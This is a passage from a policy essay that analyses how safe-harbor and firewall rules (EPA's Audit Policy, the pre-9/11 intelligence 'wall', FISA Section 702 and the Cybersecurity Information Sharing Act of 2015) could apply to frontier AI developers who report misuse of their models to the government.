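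The formula predicts that companies will disclose many paperwork violations, which save them little money, and they did. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, containing about 3,400 violations, with EPA's ordinary cases from the same years. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 percent of the self-disclosed violations and 17.0 percent of the others. The average proposed fine, before any waiver, was $5,674 per violation in the Audit Policy cases. It was $17,800 in ordinary administrative cases and $527,236 in civil court cases.

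The large share of paperwork violations partly reflects how EPA counts, since three very large cases supplied 1,493 of the violations. But when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only the first violation in each case, the two largest paperwork categories still made up more than 70 percent. A missing notice can be serious because firefighters need to know which chemicals are in a burning building, but the low proposed fines suggest that most of these violations were not serious.

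The study does not establish why companies disclosed mainly minor violations. The penalty formula is one possible explanation. Private suits are another, because disclosing and correcting a paperwork violation generally protects a company from a citizens' suit over it, while disclosing illegal discharges may help plaintiffs claim damages. A third is that missing forms are cheaper to find than leaks.

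The risk of detection also seems to affect whether companies report themselves. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. *The Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* (Stafford) found the same link with inspections among facilities that handle hazardous waste.

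By contrast, *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* (Stretesky 2006) found no evidence that inspections increased use of the policy. It compared 551 companies that disclosed violations between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had not used the policy. But the comparison group consisted of companies whose violations had been discovered without self-reporting, presumably often through inspections. With so much enforcement in both groups, the study could easily have missed an effect, so I give more weight to the other two studies.

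### Whether companies that reported did better afterwards

A company's self-report is more valuable to a regulator if the company is also fixing its problems. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, concluded that companies that disclosed violations improved their compliance and environmental performance. The numbers here come from a 2008 working paper version of the study.

Toffel and Short matched each disclosing facility with others in the same industry that had the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. The matched sample had 19,986 facilities, 688 of which had disclosed. They tracked accidental and other one-time releases of toxic chemicals at the facilities that had to report them. After disclosure, these releases fell by 20 percent relative to the matched facilities, or about 0.35 releases a year from a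 starting average of 1.7. Inspections under the Clean Air Act fell by 17 percent.

Nearly all the improvement came from facilities with clean records, where releases and inspections each fell by 23 percent. Among facilities with a recent violation or enforcement action, releases fell by 7 percent, which could easily be chance, and inspectors came as often as before. In Stafford's results for hazardous waste, by contrast, facilities with good records may have received a smaller reduction in inspections than those with poor ones.

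Matching on past records is reasonable, but it cannot account for a new plant manager who decides both to report old violations and to replace old valves. That plant would have improved without the policy. The companies also report their own release figures. So the study is decent evidence that disclosure by a company with a clean record is a sign of improvement, but weaker evidence that disclosing causes the improvement.

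EPA staff disagreed about what a disclosure meant. A former EPA attorney told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to treat one as a "red flag". One inspector said disclosure would make her less suspicious of a company, while another said it would make him more suspicious, because a facility that makes one mistake probably makes others. A company deciding whether to report cannot know which inspector it will get.

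### Trivial reports and careless companies

Critics of safe harbors worry that companies will submit trivial reports to earn goodwill. Pfaff and Sanchirico raise the possibility that some companies disclosed hundreds of minor violations to distract EPA from major ones. They could not test this, and their conversations with EPA staff were inconclusive. They also note that handling minor disclosures could take staff time away from serious cases.

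EPA has since reduced that cost by automating routine disclosures. Small reports can also be more useful in threat sharing than in pollution control, since other companies may be able to use a single attacker's address but not a report of a missing form about batteries. Small reports could still be a distraction, because a developer could send thousands of addresses every month without ever mentioning the six weeks.

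The other worry is that forgiveness makes companies careless. Suppose a company can save $600,000 by not installing a filter, but its expected penalty is $1 million, so it installs the filter. If EPA waived the entire penalty after a report, the company could skip the filter, report itself and keep the $600,000. EPA can prevent this by collecting that economic benefit, and the rule against repeat violations stops the company from trying it every year.

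These replies work best when someone can estimate how much money the company saved. EPA can look up the cost of a filter, but it would be much harder to say what a developer saved by having too few people watch its alarms, or how many it should have had. Stafford (2008) also showed in a theoretical model that promising gentler enforcement later encourages companies to look for accidental violations and fix them, but under plausible conditions they may do so instead of deliberately complying in the first place. Continued inspection seems to help. Short's later work on Clean Air Act facilities, summarized in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, found that watching companies did more than warning them to make them keep their promises to police themselves.

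### Rare and severe incidents

The EPA studies offer very little evidence about how companies would behave after a disaster, because the policy excludes violations that cause serious harm and its records therefore contain few of them. The studies also depend on large samples. Toffel and Short needed nearly 20,000 facilities to find matches for 688 that disclosed violations, and there are perhaps half a dozen frontier AI developers. If a safe harbor reduced severe AI incidents by 20 percent, it would take many years to distinguish that effect from chance.

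The chance of detection is also harder to estimate. The EPA has decades of inspection records, and nothing comparable exists for developers' misuse logs. The chance may also differ between facts about the same incident. If attackers used a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital would notice, but it might never learn that the developer's alarm had gone off six weeks earlier and that nobody had looked.

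Suppose, in the same model, that the federal penalty is again $10 million but the victims' suits would cost the developer $200 million, whether it reported the incident or somebody else exposed it. With the penalty fully waived, reporting costs $200 million, while the expected cost of silence is $210 million times the chance of detection. Reporting is cheaper only if that chance exceeds about 95 percent, compared with about 13 percent in the earlier example, where the suits cost $1.5 million. Courts might discourage silence by awarding victims more after a cover-up. But a waiver of the government's own penalty is still likely to matter less for worse incidents.

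## The wall between US intelligence and criminal investigators

Before September 2001, a firewall that officials called "the wall" kept much of the US government's intelligence from its criminal investigators. It protected people under surveillance rather than companies that volunteered reports, but it is probably the best-known example of the harm a firewall can do.

### Why the government built it

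Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, after a Senate committee found that the government had spied on Americans for their political views. The act created a secret court that decides whether agents may wiretap a suspected spy or terrorist inside the United States. The government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). A police wiretap requires probable cause of a specific serious crime, and the police must normally tell the target afterwards. FISA surveillance can last longer, and most targets never learn of it.

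Prosecutors who lacked the evidence for a criminal wiretap might therefore ask intelligence agents to get a FISA order and hand over the recordings. A similar problem had come up in the case of David Truong, whom the FBI wiretapped without a warrant in 1977 on suspicion of passing government documents to Vietnam. In 1980 a federal appeals court accepted the surveillance only for as long as its primary purpose was foreign intelligence, so prosecutors could not use what the FBI had collected after the case became mainly a criminal investigation. The Justice Department came to read a similar limit into FISA, according to the legal publisher Quimbee's summary of a later case. Under this "primary purpose" test, a judge might treat close involvement by prosecutors as a sign that the purpose had changed, so officials had good reason to keep prosecutors at a distance.

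In July 1995, Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures for contacts between the FBI and criminal prosecutors. They were less strict than their later reputation suggests. The FBI had to tell prosecutors when an intelligence investigation turned up signs of a significant federal crime. Prosecutors could advise agents on how to preserve the option of a criminal case, but could not direct or control the surveillance. The procedures did not restrict what one FBI agent could tell another.

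In practice, officials shared much less than the procedures allowed. The 9/11 Commission traced how this happened. The Justice Department's Office of Intelligence Policy and Review, which took the FBI's applications to the FISA court, made itself the gatekeeper for anything going to prosecutors, a role the procedures had not given it. The FBI's deputy director warned agents that sharing too much could end their careers. Agents came to believe that they could not share FISA material, and eventually any intelligence at all, with colleagues on criminal cases. An agent could get into trouble for sharing too much but probably not for sharing too little, so agents tended to err by withholding information.

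### What happened in the summer of 2001

Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi were two of the five men who hijacked the plane that hit the Pentagon. The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* recounts how the government missed several chances to find them. In January 2000, the CIA tracked al-Mihdhar to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Kuala Lumpur and then lost him in Bangkok. The CIA knew that he had a US visa, and by March it knew that al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. But it did not tell the FBI about the visa or put either man on the State Department's watchlist.

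In January 2001, an informant identified another guest in a photograph from Kuala Lumpur as Khallad, an al-Qaeda operative who had helped direct the bombing of the destroyer USS Cole, which killed 17 American sailors three months earlier. The identification linked al-Mihdhar to the bombing, but the FBI's main investigators on the Cole case did not learn of this link until after September 11.

On June 11, an FBI analyst whom the Commission calls "Jane" took three of the Kuala Lumpur photographs to New York and showed them to criminal agents on the Cole case. The agents asked why the photographs had been taken and where the rest were. Jane had found NSA reports about the meeting, but they carried a warning against sharing them with criminal investigators without permission from the Office of Intelligence Policy and Review, so she decided she could not pass on their contents. The reports linked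 al-Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East that the agents already knew from an earlier case.

A CIA analyst, "Dave", was at the same meeting and knew about the visa, al-Mihdhar's plan to travel to New York and al-Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles. Nobody asked him what he knew, and he volunteered nothing. He later told investigators that he was not authorized to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Two days after the meeting, al-Mihdhar got a new US visa, and on July 4 he flew to New York.

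In late August, "Mary", an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA, worked out what the old cables meant after reviewing them in her free time. Immigration officials told her and Jane that al-Mihdhar had entered the country in July, and both men were on the watchlist by August 24. On August 28, Jane sent the FBI's New York office a request to find al-Mihdhar. She marked it "Routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond.

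One of the Cole agents read the request and wanted to join the search. Jane told him that the wall excluded him because he was a criminal agent, and that he had to destroy his copy because it contained NSA information. At his request, she consulted the FBI's national security lawyers, then reported that only intelligence agents could search for al-Mihdhar or even attend an interview with him. He wrote back angrily that "someday someone will die".

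The 9/11 Commission concluded that everyone involved was confused about the rules and that Jane appeared to have misunderstood them. The agent could have looked for al-Mihdhar under the existing Cole case, and the NSA had approved sharing its information with him. Instead, the search went to one other agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He checked New York records and the hotel that al-Mihdhar had listed on his entry form. On September 11, he sent a request to Los Angeles.

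### How far the wall was to blame

The wall most clearly harmed the investigation in the last two weeks before the September 11 attacks, when the FBI analyst "Jane" interpreted it as barring the agents who knew most about al-Qaeda from the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar. He and Nawaf al-Hazmi were using their true names, and the 9/11 Commission thought a larger and quite different search might have found them, though investigators would have needed luck as well as skill even if they had started on August 23. Some FBI witnesses said agents could only have followed al-Mihdhar onto the plane. The Commission disagreed, because the government could have held both men for immigration violations or as witnesses in the USS Cole bombing case.

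The wall probably deprived investigators of a real chance to find the two men, but they missed better chances for other reasons. If the CIA had told the FBI about the visa in January 2000, agents could have looked for al-Mihdhar during the months he spent in California. FISA did not prevent the CIA from telling them, or Dave from answering questions in June. What he knew would have been more useful to the Cole agents than the NSA reports.

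The government also held back warnings in cases that had little to do with the wall. In August 2001, agents in Minneapolis detained Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student with almost no flying experience who wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. The case agent suspected that he planned to hijack a plane. The FBI's summary for other agencies left out this suspicion, and headquarters told Minneapolis not to give the agent's fuller report to the Federal Aviation Administration. Abolishing the wall in 2000 would have left many of these habits in place.

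Still, the June meeting exposed a problem that better training would not have solved. Jane did not know why the NSA reports mattered. The agents would have seen why, but they could not ask for reports they did not know about. When a firewall separates two groups, each may hold a fact that looks urgent only to the other. Suppose a developer gives CAISI the address of a server that attackers used, and CAISI's staff file it with other evidence of a failed safeguard. An FBI agent might recognize the server from an attack on a hospital, but a strict firewall would keep the agent from seeing the address.

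Labels also extended the wall to information it wasn't meant to cover. The warning on Jane's reports was meant for information from a few wiretaps, but the NSA put it on all its terrorism reports because it was too hard to work out which ones drew on those wiretaps. Staff at any receiving body would be similarly tempted to mark a whole file as protected when only one paragraph concerns the developer's own mistakes.

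### How Congress and the courts removed it

The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 loosened FISA's test to require only that gathering foreign intelligence be "a significant purpose" of the surveillance. The Justice Department wrote new procedures that let prosecutors work closely with intelligence agents, but in May 2002 the FISA court restored some of the old restrictions. The government appealed to a special court of review, which had never heard a case.

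In November 2002, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review sided with the government in *In re Sealed Case*. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court held that FISA did not require the government to show that its primary purpose was something other than criminal prosecution. It also held that the new test did not violate the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The court thought it was a mistake to treat intelligence and law enforcement as opposites, since arresting a spy is one way to stop the spying. But the government needed a real intelligence purpose beyond prosecution and could not use FISA just to investigate ordinary crime.

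If the court was right, the wall had rested for about twenty years on a misreading of the law. The error could last because only the government takes part in FISA hearings, and it had adopted the cautious reading itself. The one-sided process is also a reason for some caution about the 2002 ruling, since no opposing party could appeal it, although civil liberties groups submitted written arguments.

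### FBI searches of Section 702 data

After the wall was removed, Section 702 revived the fear that had led officials to build it. Congress added the section to FISA in 2008 to let intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from US communications companies. The FISA court approves the general procedures for up to a year and does not review each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. Some targets write to Americans, so the agencies also collect Americans' messages. The FBI can search its share of this data for an American's name without a warrant.

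The FBI has sometimes run these searches with little justification. A FISA court opinion released in 2023 described a search covering 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had enough connection to foreign influence activities to justify the search. The FBI also searched for 133 people arrested during the protests that followed George Floyd's murder in 2020.

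Congress tightened the rules in April 2024. The FBI may no longer run searches "solely designed to find and extract evidence of criminal activity". There is an exception when somebody reasonably believes that a search could help with a threat to life or of serious bodily harm, and another for legal duties to preserve or produce evidence. The Congressional Research Service describes the other main requirements for searches about Americans:

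- A supervisor or an attorney must approve the search in advance, unless there is a threat to life or of serious bodily harm.
- The FBI's deputy director must approve searches for politicians and journalists, except in emergencies.
- The person searching must write down the facts that justify it, and the FBI must record the search term, the date and who ran the search.
- FBI staff must complete training every year, and those who break the rules face escalating penalties, including loss of access.

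By the FBI's count, its searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The 2024 act can explain only part of the drop, because it largely wrote into law approval procedures that the FBI already had. The count also does not show how many of the remaining searches were improper, or how many useful ones the FBI no longer runs. Officials say that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, which is evidence for the value of the program as a whole but only weak evidence for the value of searches for Americans' data.

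The ban is narrow because of the word "solely". An agent looking for both foreign intelligence and evidence of a crime can still search. The same act widened the definition of foreign intelligence to include the international drug trade, so more investigations can now qualify. A company relying on a use restriction should check who can redefine its terms.

Many critics want a judge to approve each search for an American. One is Goitein (2026), whose *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained* argues that the law has let the government evade privacy protections. Officials reply that they usually run such searches early in an investigation, before they could show probable cause. In February 2025, a federal district court held that the Constitution normally requires a warrant for these searches. But it let prosecutors keep the evidence because the agents had reasonably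 believed they were acting lawfully.

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026. McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR that both chambers tried and failed to extend it that week, while even Republican leaders worried about the president's choice of acting intelligence director. Collection has continued because the law keeps existing court orders in force until they run out, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The current authorization lasts until March 17, 2027, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress arrives. In Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked congressional leaders to keep the renewal out of the annual defense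 bill. By mid-November, negotiators had not settled the matter.

The public still cannot tell how well the 2024 limits have worked. The privacy group EPIC has sued to obtain a FISA court opinion that it says describes "major compliance problems". Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, argues that the administration has misused Section 702 and is breaking the law to hide the misuse.

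### Letting urgent warnings through

The 2024 rules have several features that the wall lacked in practice and that a firewall for developers' reports could copy. The firewall's drafters could write an exception for danger to life in advance, as Congress did in CISA 2015 and in the law on emergency disclosures by companies. They would need to define the danger. "Serious bodily harm" might cover an attack on a hospital's computers but not the theft of a defense company's files, so the espionage campaign of September 2025 might not have qualified.

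An exception alone would probably not have helped in August 2001, because Jane marked her request "Routine". Someone has to be able to recognize that a report is urgent. One solution is to let a few analysts read material on both sides of the firewall but forbid them to open cases. If they recognized the server in the developer's report, they could ask for permission to give the FBI its address without the rest of the file.

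Staff would also need to know whom to ask for permission. The warning on the NSA reports named the office that could grant it, but in August Jane turned to the FBI's lawyers, and the Cole agent never learned that the NSA had agreed. A scheme for AI companies could name one official, with a deputy on call at night, and set a deadline of a few hours for an answer. It should also specify what happens if nobody answers. When lives may be at risk, staff should probably be free to share the facts needed for a warning and explain why afterwards.

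A fact can keep some protection after it is shared. In the hypothetical case of the developer that missed six weeks of attacks, the victims need the date of the first attack. CAISI could give the FBI that date so it can warn them, under a rule that nobody may use it against the developer. This would protect the developer less than keeping the date from the FBI, but the victims would be warned.

Training should cover what staff may share as well as what they may not. Jane told the Cole agent that the rules were in the manual, and she seems to have believed it. The 2024 act punishes improper searches, but an agent who decides not to search faces no comparable risk. Some of the 94 percent fall in searches since 2022 may therefore reflect the same caution that made agents withhold information before 2001. A receiving body could reduce this problem by reviewing a sample of the warnings its staff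 decided not to pass on.

Access logs would help detect derivative use. If a regulator later demanded the developer's records, a log could show whether anyone on the regulator's staff had opened the protected report first, but not whether someone at CAISI had mentioned its contents in conversation.

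## The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

CISA 2015 takes almost the opposite approach to the wall. One agency receives a company's report and copies it to the Justice Department, the Pentagon and others, and the law limits what all of them may do with it. Congress passed the law after discussing the need for such protections with stakeholders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

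Frontier developers can use the law like any other company. But in 2015 threat information mostly meant network addresses and malware samples, and some of what a developer knows does not fit the law's definitions well.

### What counts as a cyber threat indicator

The law protects two kinds of information. A defensive measure is anything that detects or stops a threat, such as a filter that recognizes a piece of malware, as long as it does not damage somebody else's system. A cyber threat indicator, according to the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), is information "necessary to describe or identify" one or more of the following:

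1. Malicious reconnaissance, such as probing a network for weak points.
2. A method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability.
3. A vulnerability itself, or odd activity that suggests one.
4. A method of tricking legitimate users into letting an attacker in.
5. Malicious command and control, meaning the remote operation of a system without permission.
6. The actual or potential harm from an incident, including a description of what the attackers took.
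7. Any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it.

The Act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information on it. The definition excludes anything the First Amendment protects and conduct that "solely involves" breaking a consumer term of service. For example, a user who gets a chatbot to write a kind of story that the developer's rules forbid has only broken a term of service.

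Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to a threat, either by reviewing the indicator or by using software. The company may leave in an attacker's email address because it is directly related to the threat, but it must remove a patient's name that the attacker pasted into a prompt. The duty covers only what the company knows at the time of sharing, so a company whose software misses a name has probably not broken the law.

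### One inbox and seven recipients

CISA, the agency, runs the main channel, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), through which participants' computers exchange indicators in a standard format. The U.S. Code names seven recipients: the Departments of Commerce, Defense (which includes the NSA), Energy, Homeland Security, Justice (which includes the FBI) and the Treasury, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Homeland Security must pass indicators to the others automatically, and can delay or edit them only under controls that the heads of all seven have agreed to. Other agencies, possibly including the FTC, may also get copies.

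This avoids the problem of June 2001, because an FBI agent who recognized the address of an attacker's server could see the report. But the developer gives up any hope of keeping the report from prosecutors.

The developer might prefer to tell CAISI, whose staff know more about model safeguards. The law allows that, and its limits on government use would still apply. But under section 1505 of the U.S. Code, immunity from suit covers a report to the federal government only if it goes through the Homeland Security channel, with two exceptions. A regulated company may talk to its own regulator about a threat, and any company that has already shared an indicator may discuss it to explain the threat or work out a defense. A careful lawyer would therefore have the developer send the indicators to Homeland Security before phoning CAISI.

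Companies can share threat information with each other without going through the government. Many industries already have an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for this purpose, and the immunity covers indicators that companies share through it.

### Lawsuits, rivals and public records

The immunity bars lawsuits over sharing or receiving an indicator in accordance with the act, and over monitoring a network for cybersecurity purposes. A company that shares an indicator without removing personal information as the act requires could therefore lose the immunity.

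Victims of the attacks missed during the hypothetical six weeks could still sue. The law does not create a duty to act on an indicator a company receives. That would help a second developer that ignored a warning, but not the first, whose knowledge came from its own logs.

A less obvious problem is that many businesses use AI models under contracts that promise to keep their data confidential. Section 1505 bars any cause of action for protected sharing, but section 1507 preserves contracts and terms of service. If a developer included a business customer's prompts in a threat indicator and the customer sued for breach of confidence, each side could cite one of these sections in its favor. A developer can avoid this dispute by writing an exception for threat sharing into its contracts.

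The antitrust clause, in section 1503 of the U.S. Code, lets private companies exchange indicators, or help each other investigate and stop a threat, without violating antitrust law. It does not cover price-fixing, boycotts or the exchange of customer lists. Two developers can clearly tell each other which server an attacker used. If they exchange the names of a thousand suspicious accounts and both then refuse to serve them, a plaintiff could call the names a customer list and the refusal a boycott. The developers would answer that the names identify a threat. They would probably be right about proven attackers, but their argument would be weaker for a rival that merely asked a lot of questions.

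Indicators are exempt from federal, state and local public-records laws, and officials have no discretion to release them. Giving one to the government does not waive any privilege or trade-secret protection, which is better for companies than the usual rule for privileged documents shown to an agency. This waiver rule covers only indicators and defensive measures. If the developer attached its lawyers' whole analysis of the six weeks to a list of server addresses, a plaintiff could argue that it had waived privilege for the analysis.

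### What the government may do with an indicator

The use restriction is in section 1504(d)(5) of the U.S. Code. Federal officials may disclose, keep and use indicators "solely for" five purposes:

1. A cybersecurity purpose, which means protecting a system or its information from a threat or vulnerability.
2. Identifying a threat, its source or a vulnerability.
3. Responding to, preventing or reducing a specific threat of death, serious bodily harm or serious economic harm.
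4. Responding to, preventing, investigating or prosecuting a serious threat to a minor.
5. Preventing, investigating, disrupting or prosecuting a crime that arises from a threat in the third category, or one of the listed crimes. These are fraud involving identity documents, access devices or computers; espionage; and the theft of trade secrets.

The law forbids every other use. State and local governments may use indicators for the same purposes.

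The list is broad enough to help anyone pursuing an attacker. The espionage campaign of September 2025 would fall under computer fraud, espionage and possibly serious economic harm. The 2024 exception for FBI searches does not cover serious economic harm. The list also applies to people other than attackers. If the developer's report wrongly included a security tester's account, the FBI could use the report to open a computer-fraud case against the tester. A prosecutor could also use the report against the developer's own staff if they had committed a listed crime, but misleading investors about the quality of the company's monitoring would not ordinarily be one.

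A separate clause bars federal, state and local governments from using an indicator to regulate "the lawful activities" of any company or other non-federal body, including through "an enforcement action". The same protection covers activities a company carries out under mandatory standards.

The clause covers only "lawful" activities, so an FTC lawyer could argue that it doesn't apply because the developer unlawfully deceived its customers about how promptly it catches misuse. The developer would reply that enforcement actions always allege something unlawful, so on the FTC's reading the words about enforcement would protect almost nobody. It could also point out that the list of permitted uses doesn't include punishing deceptive advertising. The FTC might then say that penalizing careless companies protects information systems and so counts as a cybersecurity purpose. That seems a stretch,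 since it would let nearly any regulator of computer security avoid the limits. The developer has the better argument, but it isn't certain to win.

An agency with authority specifically over cybersecurity threats may still use indicators to inform the "development or implementation" of regulations on information systems. Suppose ten developers report attacks that set off alarms nobody reviewed. Such an agency could write a rule requiring staff to review these alarms within a day. The developers would have to obey it from then on, but the agency could not use their indicators to fine them for past failures that no law forbade. "Implementation" is less precise than "development", and officials might say it includes choosing which companies to inspect under an existing rule.

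The ban on regulatory use protects every company, no matter who shared the indicator, so unlike an EPA penalty waiver, it might have helped Anthropic in the Fable 5 episode of June 2026. If the partner that reported the weakness had shared it as an indicator under CISA 2015, Anthropic could have argued that selling Fable 5 abroad was lawful until Commerce forbade it, and that Commerce could not use the indicator to forbid it. Commerce could have answered that keeping a hacking tool from foreign armies is a cybersecurity purpose. The same conflict could easily come up again, because Commerce is one of the seven agencies that automatically receive indicators.

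### Leads and second copies

The act has no clause on derivative use. The FAA's regulation for pilots expressly covers information derived from a report, but CISA 2015 covers only the use of the indicator itself. An FTC lawyer who read about the six weeks in an indicator could therefore demand the developer's original logs and quote only those in court.

The act's drafting history helps the developer. The Senate-passed bill, which the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces, said that indicators could not be "directly used" to regulate, and Congress left "directly" out of the final law. A court could reasonably infer that indirect use, such as following a lead, is also forbidden. But the developer would first have to discover that the lead came from its own report. The act does not require the agency to prove an independent source, as prosecutors must after compelling testimony, and it has no rule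 that keeps tainted evidence out of court. It does call for audit capabilities and for sanctions against officials who knowingly and willfully break the rules. Those might deter a careless official without helping a company already in court.

The law is much clearer about independent discovery, and it favors the enforcer. Section 1507 preserves all other legal requirements to give the government information, along with authorized law enforcement and intelligence work. The developer's logs do not become indicators just because someone copied a server address from them. If a victim complains to a state attorney general, the attorney general can demand the logs as if the report did not exist.

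Section 1507 also allows the government to use another lawful disclosure of the same facts, even one that duplicates an indicator. If the developer sends indicators to Homeland Security on Monday and a fuller account to the FBI on Tuesday to start a criminal investigation, the FBI may be free to use that account without the limits that apply to the indicators. A developer that wants the protection of those limits should label each report and avoid sending the same facts through unprotected channels. This will be hard to do during an attack, when its staff will be answering calls from several agencies.

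### The developer's report, item by item

A developer's threat report may mix information that the act clearly protects with information that it probably does not. The act has no provision that protects a whole report when only part of it qualifies.

| Item in the report | Is it a cyber threat indicator? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Address of the attacker's server | Yes | It identifies command and control |
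| Unknown flaw in another company's software | Yes | It is a security vulnerability |
| Prompts that show how the attack worked | Probably, in part | Only the necessary passages count |
| Date of the first attack | Probably | It is an attribute of the threat and helps victims measure the harm |
| Why nobody looked at the alarms | Doubtful | Defenders may not need it to identify the threat |
| A way around a safeguard against hacking | Probably | The safeguard helps protect other people's systems |
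| A way around a safeguard against biological weapons | Almost certainly not | The safeguard protects no information system |
| Prompts for a scam that only persuades people to send money | Probably not | The scam attacks people and leaves their computers alone |
| Distillation that extracts hidden reasoning | Probably | It defeats a control on confidential information |
| Distillation that collects ordinary answers | Doubtful | The model gives these answers to any customer |

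Prompts are hard to separate into protected and unprotected parts. To recognize how the attackers of September 2025 disguised their work, another developer would need to see several of their messages, but not their whole conversations, which might include stolen passwords or employees' names. A developer that shares everything risks losing protection for the unneeded material, but cutting it down to a few lines may remove what an NSA analyst would have recognized.

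Whether the statute covers information about failed AI safeguards is a close question. It defines a security control as one that protects an information system or its information from an unauthorized effort to harm it. When Claude refuses to write code for breaking into a bank, the refusal protects the bank's system, which Anthropic doesn't own. The definition doesn't require the control and the system to have the same owner, so a way around the refusal seems to be a method of defeating a security control. A government lawyer could object that Congress meant technical controls such as passwords and firewalls, but the wording supports the developer, at least for safeguards against hacking.

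The Act's protections don't cover the dangers that may worry governments most. If somebody tricked a model into explaining how to make a pathogen more contagious, that wouldn't make any computer less secure. The developer could still report it, but without the immunity, the public-records exemption or the limits on regulators. If the incident also involved an attack on a computer, such as a stolen account, the protections would cover information about that attack but not the instructions about the pathogen.

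Some kinds of distillation also fit the statute's definition better than others. Moonshot's recovery of Claude's private reasoning looks like a breach of confidentiality, one of the harms the definition lists. Collecting millions of ordinary answers is a weaker fit, because the model was supposed to give them to whoever asked. The operators may have broken Anthropic's terms, but the statute's exclusion for such violations covers only consumer terms, and business customers usually sign other ones. Even if the exclusion doesn't apply, Anthropic would have to show an unauthorized effort to harm the security or confidentiality of its system, which evidence of false identities and stolen keys would help it do. If the material did qualify, prosecutors could use it in a trade-secret case.

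Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he similarly said there is a good argument that the law's current definitions cover much of what AI requires, but that the law would "absolutely" benefit from new ones for things like distillation attacks.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, published *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) on November 20. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), experts told GAO that uncertainty about liability was a key reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools. They also said that the 2015 law's definitions predate generative AI, which makes AI-specific threats hard to report under the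 law. GAO listed long-term liability protection among 16 policy options. This evidence is expert opinion, not a count of withheld reports, but the text of the law is consistent with the complaint about definitions.

A flaw in another company's software plainly qualifies as a cyber threat indicator, so a developer that reports one through AIS sends it to seven parts of the government, perhaps before the software's owner has fixed it. As written, the Act does not allow the NSA to use the flaw to break into a foreign network, because that isn't a permitted use. Yet under section 1507, the Act also does not "affect the conduct of" authorized intelligence activities. A developer would do better to tell the software's owner first and report the flaw when a fix is ready, unless attackers are already using it.

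### How much sharing the law produced

The number of indicators shared through Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, while the law was fully in force, according to a September 2024 report by Homeland Security's inspector general. The number fell partly because a federal agency that had supplied many of the indicators stopped doing so over security concerns. The inspector general also found that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had no strategy for recruiting and keeping participants who would contribute data.

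Legal protection evidently wasn't enough to sustain heavy use of AIS. But the number of indicators shared is a poor measure of the channel's value, because one address that attackers are using today is more useful than a million old ones they have abandoned. The AIS figures also exclude sharing between companies, which the law protects too and which may well make up most of the total.

The law's two lapses should have offered a better test. Before the first, a Democratic aide on the Senate Homeland Security Committee said the flow of threat information might fall by 80 to 90 percent. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025), from the law firm Mayer Brown, warned of additional legal uncertainty because companies had lost the act's protections on liability, antitrust, public records and regulatory use.

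Daniel told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension, although the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organizations from starting or expanding. He said CISA was sending out fewer alerts, but attributed this to staff and budget cuts. Members of his alliance had already committed to sharing, so they were the companies least likely to stop. The first lapse lasted only six weeks, and many companies may have expected Congress to renew the law before anyone could sue. These observations make an immediate collapse of 80 to 90 percent look unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence about what would happen if the law disappeared for good, or about how a developer would decide whether to share prompts for the first time.

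### The privacy critics

The law's first critics thought it would give the government too much information. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, called the 2015 bill "a surveillance bill by another name", and civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation also opposed it. They objected largely to the combined effect of its clauses. Companies may share threat information despite any other law, including privacy statutes. They have to remove only the personal information they know to be irrelevant, and cannot be sued if they meet that standard. The data then goes automatically to the NSA and the FBI, which may use it in some cases that have little to do with hacking.

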